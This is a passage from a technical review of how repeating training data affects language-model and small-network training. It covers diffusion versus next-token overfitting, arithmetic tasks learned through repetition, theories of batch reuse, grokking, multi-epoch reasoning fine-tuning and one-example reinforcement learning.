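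Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, reached a different conclusion. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens and compared them on six benchmarks:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token training | 46.8% |
| Next-token training with randomly hidden input | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
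| Next-token training with weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Next-token training with 10% dropout | 51.3% |

Hiding input tokens was enough to match diffusion, even though the model still predicted from left to right. Dropout did even better. It sets a random tenth of the values inside some of the model's layers to zero at each step, so the model cannot depend on any one of them. Chen and colleagues and Xu and colleagues also found that hiding or altering input can help next-token models. The failure that Prabhudesai and colleagues saw may have occurred because they hid tokens by stopping the model from attending to them.

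The strongest evidence against a special advantage for diffusion comes from experiments that vary weight decay. Prabhudesai and colleagues used the ordinary setting of 0.1 for both kinds of model. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 257 million parameters and got a similar result at that setting, with a loss of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for next-token training. With strong decay, the losses were 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for next-token training. The two methods also had similar losses at 140 million and 664 million parameters.

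This does not prove that next-token training is better. The loss reported for a diffusion model is an upper limit on its true loss, and Xu and colleagues tuned the decay setting only for next-token models. But most of the diffusion models' lead in the original comparison seems to have come from using too little regularisation in the next-token models. Diffusion models still tolerate very long runs better, although in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* their held-out loss eventually rises too. The fitted formula puts that point at about 1,100 passes for a model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion unique tokens.

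### Learning-rate schedules, sparse models and guided reuse

The learning-rate schedule also affects overfitting, but the evidence is mixed on whether lowering the rate helps. Li and colleagues could repeat data most often when they kept the rate constant. Shin and Kim found that gradually lowering it to a tenth of its peak made the later rise in loss 7% to 12% smaller. Both results can hold, because lowering the rate can make the loss reach its lowest point earlier and still limit how much it rises afterwards. Neither result suggests that a schedule can replace regularisation. When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate near the best point of their ordinary run, the loss fell by only 0.015, compared with 0.174 for random replacement.

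Sparse models, which use only part of their parameters for each prediction, may tolerate more repetition than dense models. Li and colleagues cite research in which sparse models benefited from more passes over the data.

Developers could also use the model's own memorisation to set the number of passes and the timing of repeats, as in work by Zuo and others (2026) that Chai and Xiong mention. The schedules in that work space the repeats apart, which fits Chai and Xiong's finding that replaying the same block several times in a row is very harmful.

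### Delaying overfitting or lowering the best loss

A lower loss at the end of a long run can mean that the model reached a better minimum, or only that it got worse more slowly afterwards. Shin and Kim separated these effects on artificial text for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss, H. They divided the final loss into four parts:

L_final = H + (L_abundant − H) + (L_min − L_abundant) + (L_final − L_min)

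L_abundant is the loss the same model reaches with plentiful data, and L_min is its lowest loss on the small corpus. The first bracket measures what the model fails to learn even with plentiful data. The second measures how much scarce data raises its lowest loss, and the third measures how much the loss rises after reaching L_min.

On two of the three artificial sources examined this way, random replacement cut the third bracket by about 60% but left L_min unchanged, so it would not have helped a developer who stopped training at the minimum. On the third source, which was the most predictable, replacement raised L_min by 0.12.

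On real text, replacement improved the final loss much more than the lowest loss reached during training. After about 22 passes over 7.4 million tokens, it lowered the final loss by 0.93 for Korean web text and 1.14 for Japanese. The lowest loss in each run improved by only 0.06 and 0.09, and the Korean improvement was within the variation between runs. When Shin and Kim instead chose the best of five shorter runs, each with its own learning-rate schedule, the gains were 0.16 and 0.08. For computer code, replacement lowered the final loss by 0.24 but slightly raised the lowest loss.

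The gains from strong weight decay and averaging are the more useful kind because Kim and colleagues measured them against ordinary models already trained for the best number of passes. Averaging can help without delaying overfitting, since the best models to average are more overfitted than a good single model. The augmentations of Chen and colleagues also lowered the minimum loss, at least with weak decay, but delaying overfitting for longer did not necessarily produce a better model. Their combined augmentations with 15% random tokens kept improving for 292 passes but ended with a higher loss than the version with 5%, which stopped improving after 68.

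Delaying the rise in held-out loss still has some value, because many developers fix the length of a run in advance, and those with very little text may not be able to hold back enough of it to find where that loss is lowest. But on the artificial sources, models trained with random replacement reproduced more 50-token training passages word for word than models trained without it, so a flatter loss curve does not mean that a model has stored less of its training text.

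## Tasks that models learn only, or faster, with repeated examples

On some mathematical tasks, a small model can learn more from 25 million examples seen 42 times each than from a billion seen once, and it learns some of these tasks only when examples repeat. Linear theories cannot explain this, because in them a repeated example never helps more than a fresh one. In the language experiments so far, however, training on repeated text was almost never better than training equally long on fresh text.

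### Three arithmetic tasks

Charton and Kempe trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on problems that a computer can generate without limit. This let them compare repeated examples with any number of new ones. The models had 35 million parameters, or 22 million for the third task.

One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers between 1 and 1 million. About 61% of random pairs have a greatest common divisor of 1, so a model that always answered 1 would look fairly accurate. Charton and Kempe instead counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 a model could recognise. After about a billion training examples, repeats included, the averages were:

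| Distinct examples | Times the model saw each one | Divisors learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1,000 | 21 |
| 5 million | about 200 | 38 |
| 25 million | 42 | 62 |
| 50 million | 21 | 60 |
| 100 million | 10 | 37 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 27 |

The smallest sets led to overfitting, and the largest gave too little repetition. The best size increased with the length of the run. With 30 million training examples in all, sets of 1 million and 5 million did best. A set of 10 million did best between 150 million and 300 million training examples, and a set of 25 million did best from 450 million onwards.

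For the second task, the model had to multiply two numbers of up to 1 million and give the remainder after division by 67. Here repetition decided whether the model learned anything. Each run used 600 million training examples:

| Distinct examples | Times the model saw each one | Models above 50% accuracy | Models at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 or 10 million | 60 to 600 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
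| 25 million | 24 | 13 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 22 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Models trained on fresh examples always answered 0, which is right about 3% of the time. Models that learned the task improved in jumps separated by long flat stretches. Charton and Kempe extended some runs to 2 billion examples. None of the 19 models trained on fresh data learned the task, but 5 of the 19 trained on 100 million distinct examples did, after seeing each example about 20 times. Models trained on 100 million distinct examples had failed in the shorter runs because six repeats were too few.

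The third task was to compute the eigenvalues of a symmetric 10 × 10 matrix, ten numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. Charton had found earlier that a model needed eight layers to do this. With repeated examples, 4 of 30 four-layer models learned the task, while none of the 5 trained on fresh examples did. This is weak evidence that repetition helps, since five models with the same 13% chance of success would all fail about half the time. Charton's earlier failures with four-layer models on fresh data make the difference more believable.

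Whether a model benefits from repetition can depend on its random seed. Charton and Kempe trained ten models, identical except for the seed, on the same 200,000 5 × 5 matrices. In all ten, the held-out loss levelled off after about ten passes. Six models then began to overfit and stayed at about 2% accuracy. The other four suddenly learned the task, reached over 95%, and did not start to overfit until about 50 passes. Repetition thus speeds up both learning and overfitting, and a model that overfits first may never learn the task.

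### Two-set training

A developer with plenty of data can get the benefit of repetition without discarding most of that data. In Charton and Kempe's *two-set training*, the software picks a small random subset of S examples at the start, then draws each training example from this subset with probability p and from the rest of the data otherwise. In a run of T examples, each member of the subset appears about pT/S times.

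For common divisors, a subset of 50,000 examples and a 0.25 probability of drawing from it worked best. In a run of 600 million examples, the model saw each example in the subset about 3,000 times and each of the other 100 million four to five times. It learned 69 divisors, compared with 27 when all examples were equally frequent (an overview figure in the paper gives 37). When unlimited fresh examples replaced the 100 million, repeating the subset raised the score from 25 to 67.

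Two-set training also let models learn multiplication from large datasets. At the best settings, 54% of models reached 99% accuracy with 100 million distinct examples and 58% did with unlimited examples, while no model did in ordinary training runs of the same length. Averaged over all the settings in Charton and Kempe's detailed results, the rates were 38% and 31%. With 25 million distinct examples, the best of five settings succeeded in 50% of runs, but the average across all five was 22%, about the same as the 24% for ordinary training. For this task, two-set training seems to help mainly when the dataset is too large for ordinary training to repeat the examples often enough.

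Charton and Kempe then changed one part of the method at a time:

- *Choosing the repeated examples.* Easy examples, small numbers and rare divisors mostly did no better than a random subset. A subset balanced by number size and divisor reached 73, but training on that kind of data alone gives 91, so the balance probably matters more than the repetition.
- *Replacing the subset.* Switching to new examples after 25 to 100 uses still gave 61 to 63 divisors. The model therefore does not need to see any one example thousands of times.
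- *Separating the batches.* When each batch came entirely from the subset or entirely from the rest, models never learned more than 15 divisors, and none learned multiplication.
- *Smoothing the frequencies.* Letting the frequency decline gradually across the dataset, with no sharp division into two sets, gave up to 65 divisors.
- *Changing the optimiser.* The advantage held under four training set-ups. The best models learned 24 to 30 divisors from fresh data alone and 66 to 70 when a repeated subset was added.

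The random subset contains no special information, and each example in it recurs only about once every 200,000 training examples, or roughly every 3,100 batches. Charton and Kempe ask how a transformer could tell an example it has seen before from a new one. Later theories suggest that repetition can change how training proceeds without the model having to tell them apart.

### What a second step on the same example adds

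Mathematicians have studied the value of reusing examples in a simpler problem, called a single-index model. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and the label depends only on z, one weighted sum of those numbers. The learner has to discover the weights.

Suppose the label is y = z³ − 3z, and z follows a standard bell curve. A network that starts with small random weights first learns whatever rises and falls in proportion to the label. Here nothing does, because the average of y × z is the average of z⁴ minus three times the average of z², which is 3 − 3 = 0. But the cube of the label is strongly related to z, and the average of y³ × z is 324. A learner that could use y³ would find the weights much sooner.

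Training twice on the same example makes such powers of the label available. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, show this with a single neuron whose output is σ(w · x), where x is the input, w the neuron's weights and σ a curved function. The weights start at zero. The first step on an example adds a multiple of y · x to them, so w · x for that example is now c · y, where c depends on the step size and the length of x. The second step on the same example then adds

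η · y · σ′(c · y) · x

Here η is the learning rate and σ′ is the slope of σ. Because σ is curved, the expression y · σ′(c · y) can contain y², y³ and higher powers. This would not happen if the second step used a fresh example. Two long lists of random numbers are almost unrelated, so the weights left by the first example contain almost no information about the label of the second.

After one step, the weights still do not point in the right direction, but the neuron's response to each training example already depends on that example's label. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) call this "hidden progress" in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*. They proved that for many target functions, two steps on one batch of size proportional to d are enough to find the right direction. In a simulation with d = 5,000 and the cubic label above, two steps on the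 same 15,000 examples found the direction, while training with a new batch at each step did not. Ordinary one-pass training on one example at a time needs a number of examples that grows as d².

Lee and colleagues extended the result from finding a direction to learning the whole function. With a modified training procedure that reuses batches, a network can learn any polynomial of z from a number of examples nearly proportional to d. Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, showed that repetition doesn't require a large batch. For polynomial labels, using each example twice in a row and then discarding it is enough to find the direction.

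Reuse helps much less when the label is the same for z and −z, as with z², because no power of the label can distinguish a direction from its opposite. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) still finds a small advantage for a squared label. One-pass training needs on the order of d · log d examples, while training on the full dataset at every step needs on the order of d if the neuron's response is capped.

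These proofs show that repeating data can let a model learn a pattern it otherwise could not, but they do not closely match Charton and Kempe's experiments. The two steps on an example are consecutive in the proofs, whereas two-set training has thousands of batches between them, each of which changes the weights.

### Finding the relevant tokens sooner

Attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier token influences a prediction, could make repetition useful in another way. At the start of training, attention is spread almost evenly, so the one token that matters in a long passage has hardly any influence.

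*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a task in which the answer depends only on the last of T tokens, each represented by d random numbers. The model has to learn both to attend to that token and to calculate the answer from it, and each is hard to learn without the other. While attention is spread out, the signal for learning the right calculation is weak, and until the model has learned part of the calculation, attending to the right token does not improve its answers. The loss therefore plateaus for a long time, then drops suddenly once progress on each part speeds up the other.

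To add repetition, Zucchet and colleagues put the same token in the relevant position with probability p and left the rest of the sequence random. The model soon learns to handle that token, which increases its attention to the right position, and it then learns the other tokens faster too. In their simplified model, the length of the plateau is proportional to

√d · T / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64, repeating a token in half the sequences cuts the plateau to a quarter of its length, but repeating it in a tenth of them shortens it by about 17%. The speed-up also appears when the test data contain no repetition.

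A second test used associative recall, in which the model reads a list of paired symbols, then sees one symbol again and has to name its partner. Asking about two particular symbols more often across training sequences made the model learn up to twice as fast. Showing the relevant pair several times within one sequence made it learn up to four times as fast.

The advantage of repetition was temporary. In the simplified model, training with repetition is slower in the long run because the model learns the less frequent tokens late. In associative recall, too much repetition led models to learn shortcuts, such as naming the most frequent partner, that failed on ordinary test data.

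This account would fit the flat stretches and sudden jumps in modular multiplication. But Zucchet and colleagues repeated single tokens within otherwise new sequences, while Charton and Kempe repeated whole problems. Attention also cannot be the full explanation, because networks without attention benefit from small datasets too.

### Chance imbalances and the growth of layers

In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that repeating examples sped up learning on a task called sparse parity. Each input is a list of 20 values, each +1 or −1, so there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. The label is the product of six of the values, and the network has to learn which six. A simple two-layer network learned the task in about 1,500 steps when every step used the same random subset of 16,384 inputs, but needed more than 2,000 when every step used all possible inputs. Each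 step on the smaller set also took much less computation, and Liu and colleagues estimated that total computation fell about a hundredfold.

The batch-reuse theory cannot explain this result. Both networks used their whole dataset at every step, so both could extract higher powers of the label. Those powers are also useless here, because a label of +1 or −1 has a square of 1 and a cube equal to itself. The smaller set also cannot have helped by reducing random variation between batches, because every batch was the same full dataset.

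Liu and colleagues attribute the speed-up to the way the layers depend on each other. The first layer has to find the relevant inputs, but the size of its updates depends on the second layer's weights, which start small. In a simplified network learning the parity of two inputs, the push that enlarges a second-layer weight is roughly 1/d when training uses all possible examples. A random sample of N examples is slightly unbalanced by chance, which adds a push of about 1/√N. With d = 1,000 and N = 10,000, this chance push is about ten times the regular one. Reusing the same sample at every step keeps the chance push in the same direction, so the second layer grows quickly and the first layer then learns faster. With fresh samples, the chance pushes would largely cancel out.

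If this is right, the labels in the small set should not need to be correct. Liu and colleagues tested this by training first on a small set with random labels and then on the large set with true ones. The network learned the real task about as quickly as when the small set had true labels. How much the second layer grew relative to the first depended on the size of the small set, not on whether its labels were correct. Training first with random labels also helped a transformer learn modular addition faster. Random labels contain no information about the task, so this is strong evidence that repetition can help just by changing the state of the network.

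Adjusting the layers directly should then remove the need for a small dataset. In the parity task, using a much higher learning rate for the first layer than for the second greatly reduced the small set's advantage, and starting with smaller first-layer weights and larger weights elsewhere eliminated it. The small set still made training less sensitive to these settings, reducing the need for a long search to find good ones.

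In transformers, the adjustment that mattered was to the parameters that control attention. The best learning rate for these parameters was 3.6 times the general rate when training used fresh data, but only 2.5 times when it made 100 passes over a small set. Making their starting values eight times larger also helped the models trained on fresh data. This narrowed the difference between fresh and repeated data in several tasks but did not always close it. The result fits with the work by Zucchet and colleagues, since larger starting values make attention less evenly spread from the start.

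Liu and colleagues also tested whether imbalances in the inputs alone explained the speed-up. Models still learned faster from small sets with those imbalances removed, and adding similar imbalances to fresh data gave little speed-up unless the imbalances came from fewer than 32 examples.

Their theorem is less convincing than their experiments. It covers only a single neuron, and the advantage it implies grows with network width, whereas in the experiments the advantage was greatest in narrow networks. They suggest that very wide networks learn fewer new features under standard settings, an effect the theorem does not capture.

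Liu and colleagues did not run these tests on Charton and Kempe's tasks. Charton and Kempe varied the optimiser but did not tune the layers separately, so better settings might make multiplication modulo 67 learnable from fresh data. The sampling account explains why a random subset works as well as a chosen one. None of the three accounts explains why the repeated and new examples have to appear in the same batches.

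### Why this is not grokking

Researchers often compare these results to grokking, in which a model fits its training data perfectly but generalises to new data only after much more training. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered it in small transformers trained on tables of simple operations such as modular arithmetic (*Grokking*, 2022). In some runs, accuracy on new cases rose from chance to perfect well after the model had begun to overfit. Models with smaller training sets needed longer training to generalise.

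Like grokking, the learning that Charton and Kempe observed involved many passes over synthetic data, but the order of events differed. In grokking, the model fits the training set first and generalises later. Charton and Kempe's successful models learned the general rule before overfitting, and in the eigenvalue experiment, the six models that overfitted first did not recover within the run's 150 passes. Charton and Kempe also used millions of examples, compared with hundreds or thousands in grokking experiments, and their results depended much less on the optimiser.

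The cause of grokking is still in dispute. According to *Omnigrok* (2022), a network with large weights can fit the training data without generalising, and generalises only after its weights slowly shrink. The researchers also produced grokking on images, film reviews and molecules by choosing the starting conditions, though the effect was weaker than on arithmetic. Later work has shown that grokking can occur without a penalty on large weights and without the weights shrinking. Other researchers describe it as a late switch from adjusting a network's initial features to learning new ones. A literature review in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) concludes that no unified explanation exists.

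A sudden rise in test accuracy is not enough to determine its cause. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model in which a learner can have almost the right value for the useful feature and still score badly because it has also fitted irrelevant ones. A learner that has not yet found the useful feature could produce the same curve.

Faster learning from repetition and grokking may still overlap. When Zucchet and colleagues heavily repeated sequences in an associative recall task, test accuracy sometimes began to rise only late in training, much as in grokking. They suggest that the model eventually learned from the few sequences that were not repeated. Developers can tell the two patterns apart by tracking training and held-out accuracy. If both rise at about the same time, repetition has made learning faster, but if held-out accuracy rises long after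 training accuracy, the model is grokking.

### From synthetic tasks to language

Each of these tasks can be solved with a compact rule. Once a model knows how to find a common divisor, it learns nothing new from another pair of numbers, so it loses little by seeing fewer pairs. But a fresh page of text usually contains words and facts that the model could not learn by rereading other pages. This difference may explain why repeated text rarely beat fresh text in the language experiments.

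Liu and colleagues do not expect to see the effect directly in most ordinary text, because web collections already contain many near-copies and free-form writing lacks the clear structure of their tasks. They expect it more in structured problems such as formal reasoning, and they point to a similar advantage in fine-tuning on mathematics and code. In their experiments, the benefit of small datasets grew with the difficulty of the task and the depth of the network but shrank with its width. Large language models are both deeper and wider than the networks they tested, so these trends do not show whether the benefit would be larger or smaller at that scale.

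Charton and Kempe believe that accidental copies already help language models during pretraining and that two-set training could be useful in fine-tuning, where developers usually remove duplicates, but they tested neither idea. In the closest language test, Chai and Xiong's mixtures of repeated and new text all had higher held-out loss than fresh text alone. But held-out loss is averaged over all tokens, so repetition could help a model learn a particular skill sooner without visibly lowering the average if that skill affects only a few tokens.

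The synthetic results also suggest that repetition would be most useful early in training. Liu and colleagues got some of their fastest learning by starting with a small subset and enlarging it in several stages. The small subset got the layers growing early, and the later data kept the model from overfitting. Some of the benefit might come from compensating for poor layer-wise settings, so language model developers trying this would have to compare it with a run on fresh data with equally well-tuned settings.

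## Fine-tuning for many epochs on few examples

Fine-tuning a language model to reason is the main case in which training on repeated text works better than training for equally long on fresh text. Developers start with a base model, which has been pretrained but not trained as an assistant, and train it on worked solutions that can run to thousands of tokens before reaching an answer. A stronger model, called the teacher, usually writes these solutions. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) found that many passes over a few thousand solutions produced much better models than one pass over 51,200.

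### A fixed number of updates

Kopiczko and colleagues fixed the number of gradient steps, with one example per step, and varied how many of the examples were distinct. The largest budget, 51,200 steps, allows one epoch on 51,200 examples or 32 epochs on 1,600. Their grid covered 200 to 51,200 examples and 1 to 256 epochs. Every run started from the base model and had its own learning-rate schedule. The test questions came from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. At the full budget, average accuracy was:

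| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

They suggest using token accuracy, the share of tokens in the training solutions that the model ranks as most likely, to decide when to stop training. It depended mainly on the number of epochs and hardly at all on the number of examples. For Olmo3-7B it was 76% after one epoch, 92% after eight and 98% after 16, and test accuracy levelled off at about the same point.

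Training until token accuracy is perfect can harm some models. Qwen3-4B scored best on the tests after eight epochs, when its token accuracy was 96%. By 32 epochs it had memorised every token and its score had fallen by six points, and by 128 epochs its score was less than half its best. The results for all three models suggest stopping when token accuracy reaches about 96% to 98%.

Too much repetition may not be the only cause of this decline. With a fixed training budget, more epochs also mean fewer different examples, which can also lower accuracy. In another experiment, Olmo3-7B trained for 32 epochs reached 30.1% accuracy with 800 training examples but 24.5% with 200.

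### Learning to finish an answer

After one epoch, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. An unfinished answer counts as wrong, so a model can gain a great deal just by learning to stop. Kopiczko and colleagues give a breakdown for GPQA:

| Epochs | Answers finished | Correct, out of all answers | Correct, out of finished answers |
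|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| 16 | 99% | 40% | 41% |

Overall accuracy tripled, but accuracy among finished answers hardly changed. If the one-epoch model had finished every answer and kept the same accuracy, it would have done as well as the 16-epoch model.

Across all three tests, the model that finished only 24% of its answers got 17% of the questions right, so roughly 70% of its finished answers were correct, compared with about 44% after 32 epochs. It probably would not have kept the 70% rate if it had finished every answer, because it seems to have finished mostly the easier questions. The repeated training may therefore also have improved reasoning on harder questions, but this breakdown doesn't measure by how much. A cleaner test would stop every model's reasoning at the same length and ask for an answer.

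### The learning rate and a near-replication

Kopiczko and colleagues chose each model's learning rate by testing single-epoch runs, then used it for that model's other runs. This favours single-epoch training, so it cannot explain why repetition did better, but it may explain why some repeated runs got worse. Qwen3-4B, which declined earliest, was trained at a rate 50% higher than that of the other two models. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) reports a similar problem in a different fine-tuning task. At a low learning rate, results improved from 4 to 16 epochs. At a rate ten times higher, further training lowered the training loss but made the results worse.

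The closest replication supports the main finding. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters for 640 steps on mathematical solutions:

| Examples | Epochs | Examples per step | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 45.4% |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 59.9% | 51.7% |
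| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% |

The first two runs took about the same amount of computation, and the one that repeated its data did clearly better. The third processed eight times as many examples and did best. When computation is limited, repeating a smaller dataset works better than a single pass over a larger one, but repeating the larger dataset works better still if there is enough computation to do it.

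Ren and colleagues also found that judging fine-tuning after one epoch can be misleading. On several tests outside mathematics, scores fell early in training, then recovered and ended above those of the base model. Answers grew much longer as scores fell and shorter as they recovered, which again suggests that the model was learning to end its reasoning. Correct answers from later checkpoints also included more self-checking, so the model probably learned more than when to stop.

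Repetition eventually did harm in these experiments. Sixteen epochs were safe when the learning rate fell during the run, but with a constant rate twice as high, scores dropped on most tests, including mathematics.

### When held-out loss is a poor guide

Kopiczko and colleagues' best models were badly overfitted by the usual measure, loss on held-out solutions. This loss rose with each doubling of the epochs, while test accuracy improved. Held-out loss measures how well a model predicts the exact wording of someone else's solution. A model that becomes confident in one way of solving problems can predict that wording less well and still reach the right answer.

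OpenAI's researchers saw the same pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired labellers. Held-out loss began to rise after one epoch, but more epochs still improved both people's ratings of the answers and scores from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

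The reward model overfitted quickly, so the researchers trained it for only one epoch. Further passes clearly worsened its predictions on new comparisons. Labellers had ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so every answer appeared in several comparisons. When the researchers shuffled these comparisons together, even one pass caused overfitting, so they put all the comparisons for a prompt into the same training step. People often disagree about which answer is better, and a reward model that keeps training on such labels makes overconfident predictions, as in the earlier example of logistic regression with wrong labels. The reward model also has no other skill, such as solving problems, that could improve while its predictions get worse.

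Evidence from commercial fine-tuning is less favourable to repetition. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models for up to eight epochs on 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks. Held-out loss was lowest at about two epochs. They also compared two passes over 5,000 examples with one pass over 10,000, and four passes with two, so that the total number of examples processed stayed the same. The larger set gave lower loss in all 12 comparisons. This proves little by itself, since loss may again be a poor guide. An automatic judge built with the customers rated the eight-epoch models as good as the two-epoch ones or better.

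Other abilities declined more. One model with 8 billion parameters followed explicit instructions on a general test 78% of the time before it was fine-tuned on customer support, 73% after two epochs and 34% after eight. The loss was larger in a single further run that kept the learning rate constant, so repetition may not be the only cause. Kopiczko and colleagues found less forgetting with many epochs on 200 examples than with equally long single passes over more data, but they tested general knowledge, not instruction-following.

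Developers vary widely in how many epochs they use. Kopiczko and colleagues list two epochs on more than 2 million examples for Olmo 3, two or three for DeepSeek-R1, and 5 for s1 and 15 for LIMO, two reasoning recipes with a thousand examples or fewer. More recent work on AI agents stays within this range. *CoT-Factory* (2026) used three epochs on 1,341 long records of agents at work, and *D-Skill* (2026) used five on a teacher's attempts at tasks, including failed ones. Higher counts are possible on some data. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), even the loss on the fine-tuning text did not start to rise until after 64 epochs.

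### Drawing out ability or adding it

Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition mostly draws out abilities the base model already has (elicitation) instead of teaching new ones (acquisition). Their strongest evidence comes from training Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on 400 solutions with wrong final answers and comparing it with the same model trained on 400 correct ones. Training on the wrong solutions gave higher scores on GPQA (29.3% against 23.4%) and AIME 2024 (40.0% against 37.3%), and a slightly lower score on AIME 2025 (33.3% against 34.2%).

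They think the wrong solutions may have helped because they came from harder problems. A long solution can also contain many sound steps and fail only near the end, so the result does not show that reasoning quality is irrelevant. When Ren and colleagues used generally low-quality solutions, most scores fell below the base model's. But a survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), describes work in which just ten examples with corrupted content, which can teach a format but hardly any mathematics, substantially improved reasoning.

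The experiments with different teachers fit pure elicitation less well. Kopiczko and colleagues generated solutions with two teachers, of 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, and trained Olmo3-7B on each teacher's solutions for 16 epochs. Going from 400 to 1,600 examples raised accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5% with the larger teacher, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% with the smaller one. If the solutions only elicited reasoning the model could already do, the teacher's quality and the extra examples should have mattered less. Repetition helped with both teachers. At the same number of steps, a single epoch on the smaller teacher's solutions gave 2.2% accuracy.

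Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, tested the two cases separately. For an existing skill, he used a base model with 9 billion parameters that already solved 94.7% of the test problems in mathematics when the software made it reason first. He trained it on its own correct solutions in three ways, each with 4,480 training examples in all:

- *Drilled:* 579 solutions to as many problems, about eight times each.
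- *Once-trained:* 4,480 solutions to as many problems, once each.
- *Fresh-solution:* the same 579 problems about eight times each, with a different solution each time.

All three models ended at about 95%. Before training, the model reasoned unprompted in 39% of its answers; after drilling or a single pass, it did so in all of them. Training made the model reason more often but not better, and repetition gave no advantage because one pass was enough to produce this change.

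Sheikh also tested a new skill, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7. The base model solved 0.2% of these problems. After training on worked solutions, the drilled model solved 37.9%, the once-trained model solved 66.3%, and the fresh-solution model scored between the two. This is a single artificial task, but it is the most direct evidence that repetition's advantage in reasoning does not extend to procedures a model doesn't already know. The setup also differs from that of the small networks that learned arithmetic only from repeated examples, which had no pretraining and trained on millions of problems. A model must also acquire new facts, so the results on reasoning don't indicate how many passes it needs to learn them.

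### Reinforcement learning on one problem

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts instead of a teacher's solutions. It writes several answers to the same problem, software checks them, and training makes the answers that did better than average more likely.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 74.0%, compared with 75.2% after training on 1,209 problems. The model made 1,024 attempts at the sail problem at each training step. Within 100 steps it almost always solved the problem, but its scores on other problems kept rising. After about 1,400 steps, its reasoning on the training problem turned into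 multilingual gibberish, while its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

In this kind of training, only the problem repeats. Each attempt is a new text, much as in Sheikh's fresh-solution model, and this may be why overfitting took more than a million attempts. Variety also seems to matter for the gains, since progress largely stopped after about 150 steps without a loss term that encourages varied output.

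Much of the improvement did not come from solving the sail problem. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward for correct answers and kept only the term that encourages variety, the model still scored 63.4%, which preserved about 70% of the full gain in that comparison. Part of the gain came from presenting answers in the expected format, as it did with training on the full set. The base model could already do nearly all of the sail problem and usually got only the final cube root wrong.

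Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested whether one problem is enough when a model starts out weak. For logic puzzles, they used a logic problem as the single example:

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, logic puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 1.5% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| One, chosen by the method of Wang and colleagues | 65.2% | 0.8% | 30.3% | 0.8% |
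| Full set | 71.0% | 42.6% | 38.6% | 21.0% |

Training on one problem worked well only for Qwen on mathematics. When trained on the full set, both models learned to solve many of the logic puzzles. Reinforcement learning can therefore add ability, or at least bring out ability that rarely shows, if the problems are varied enough.

Some of Qwen's gain in mathematics may come from test problems in its training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word in 21% of cases, and Llama in 4%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) shows that a newer Qwen model improved even when training rewarded incorrect answers, whereas Llama and OLMo models did not. It attributes this difference to memorised test material. But leaked tests cannot explain all of the gain. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on one problem and raised its score from 27.2% to between 60%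 and 69% on a set of puzzles that it could not complete from memory. Before this training, the model could already solve many of these puzzles given several attempts.

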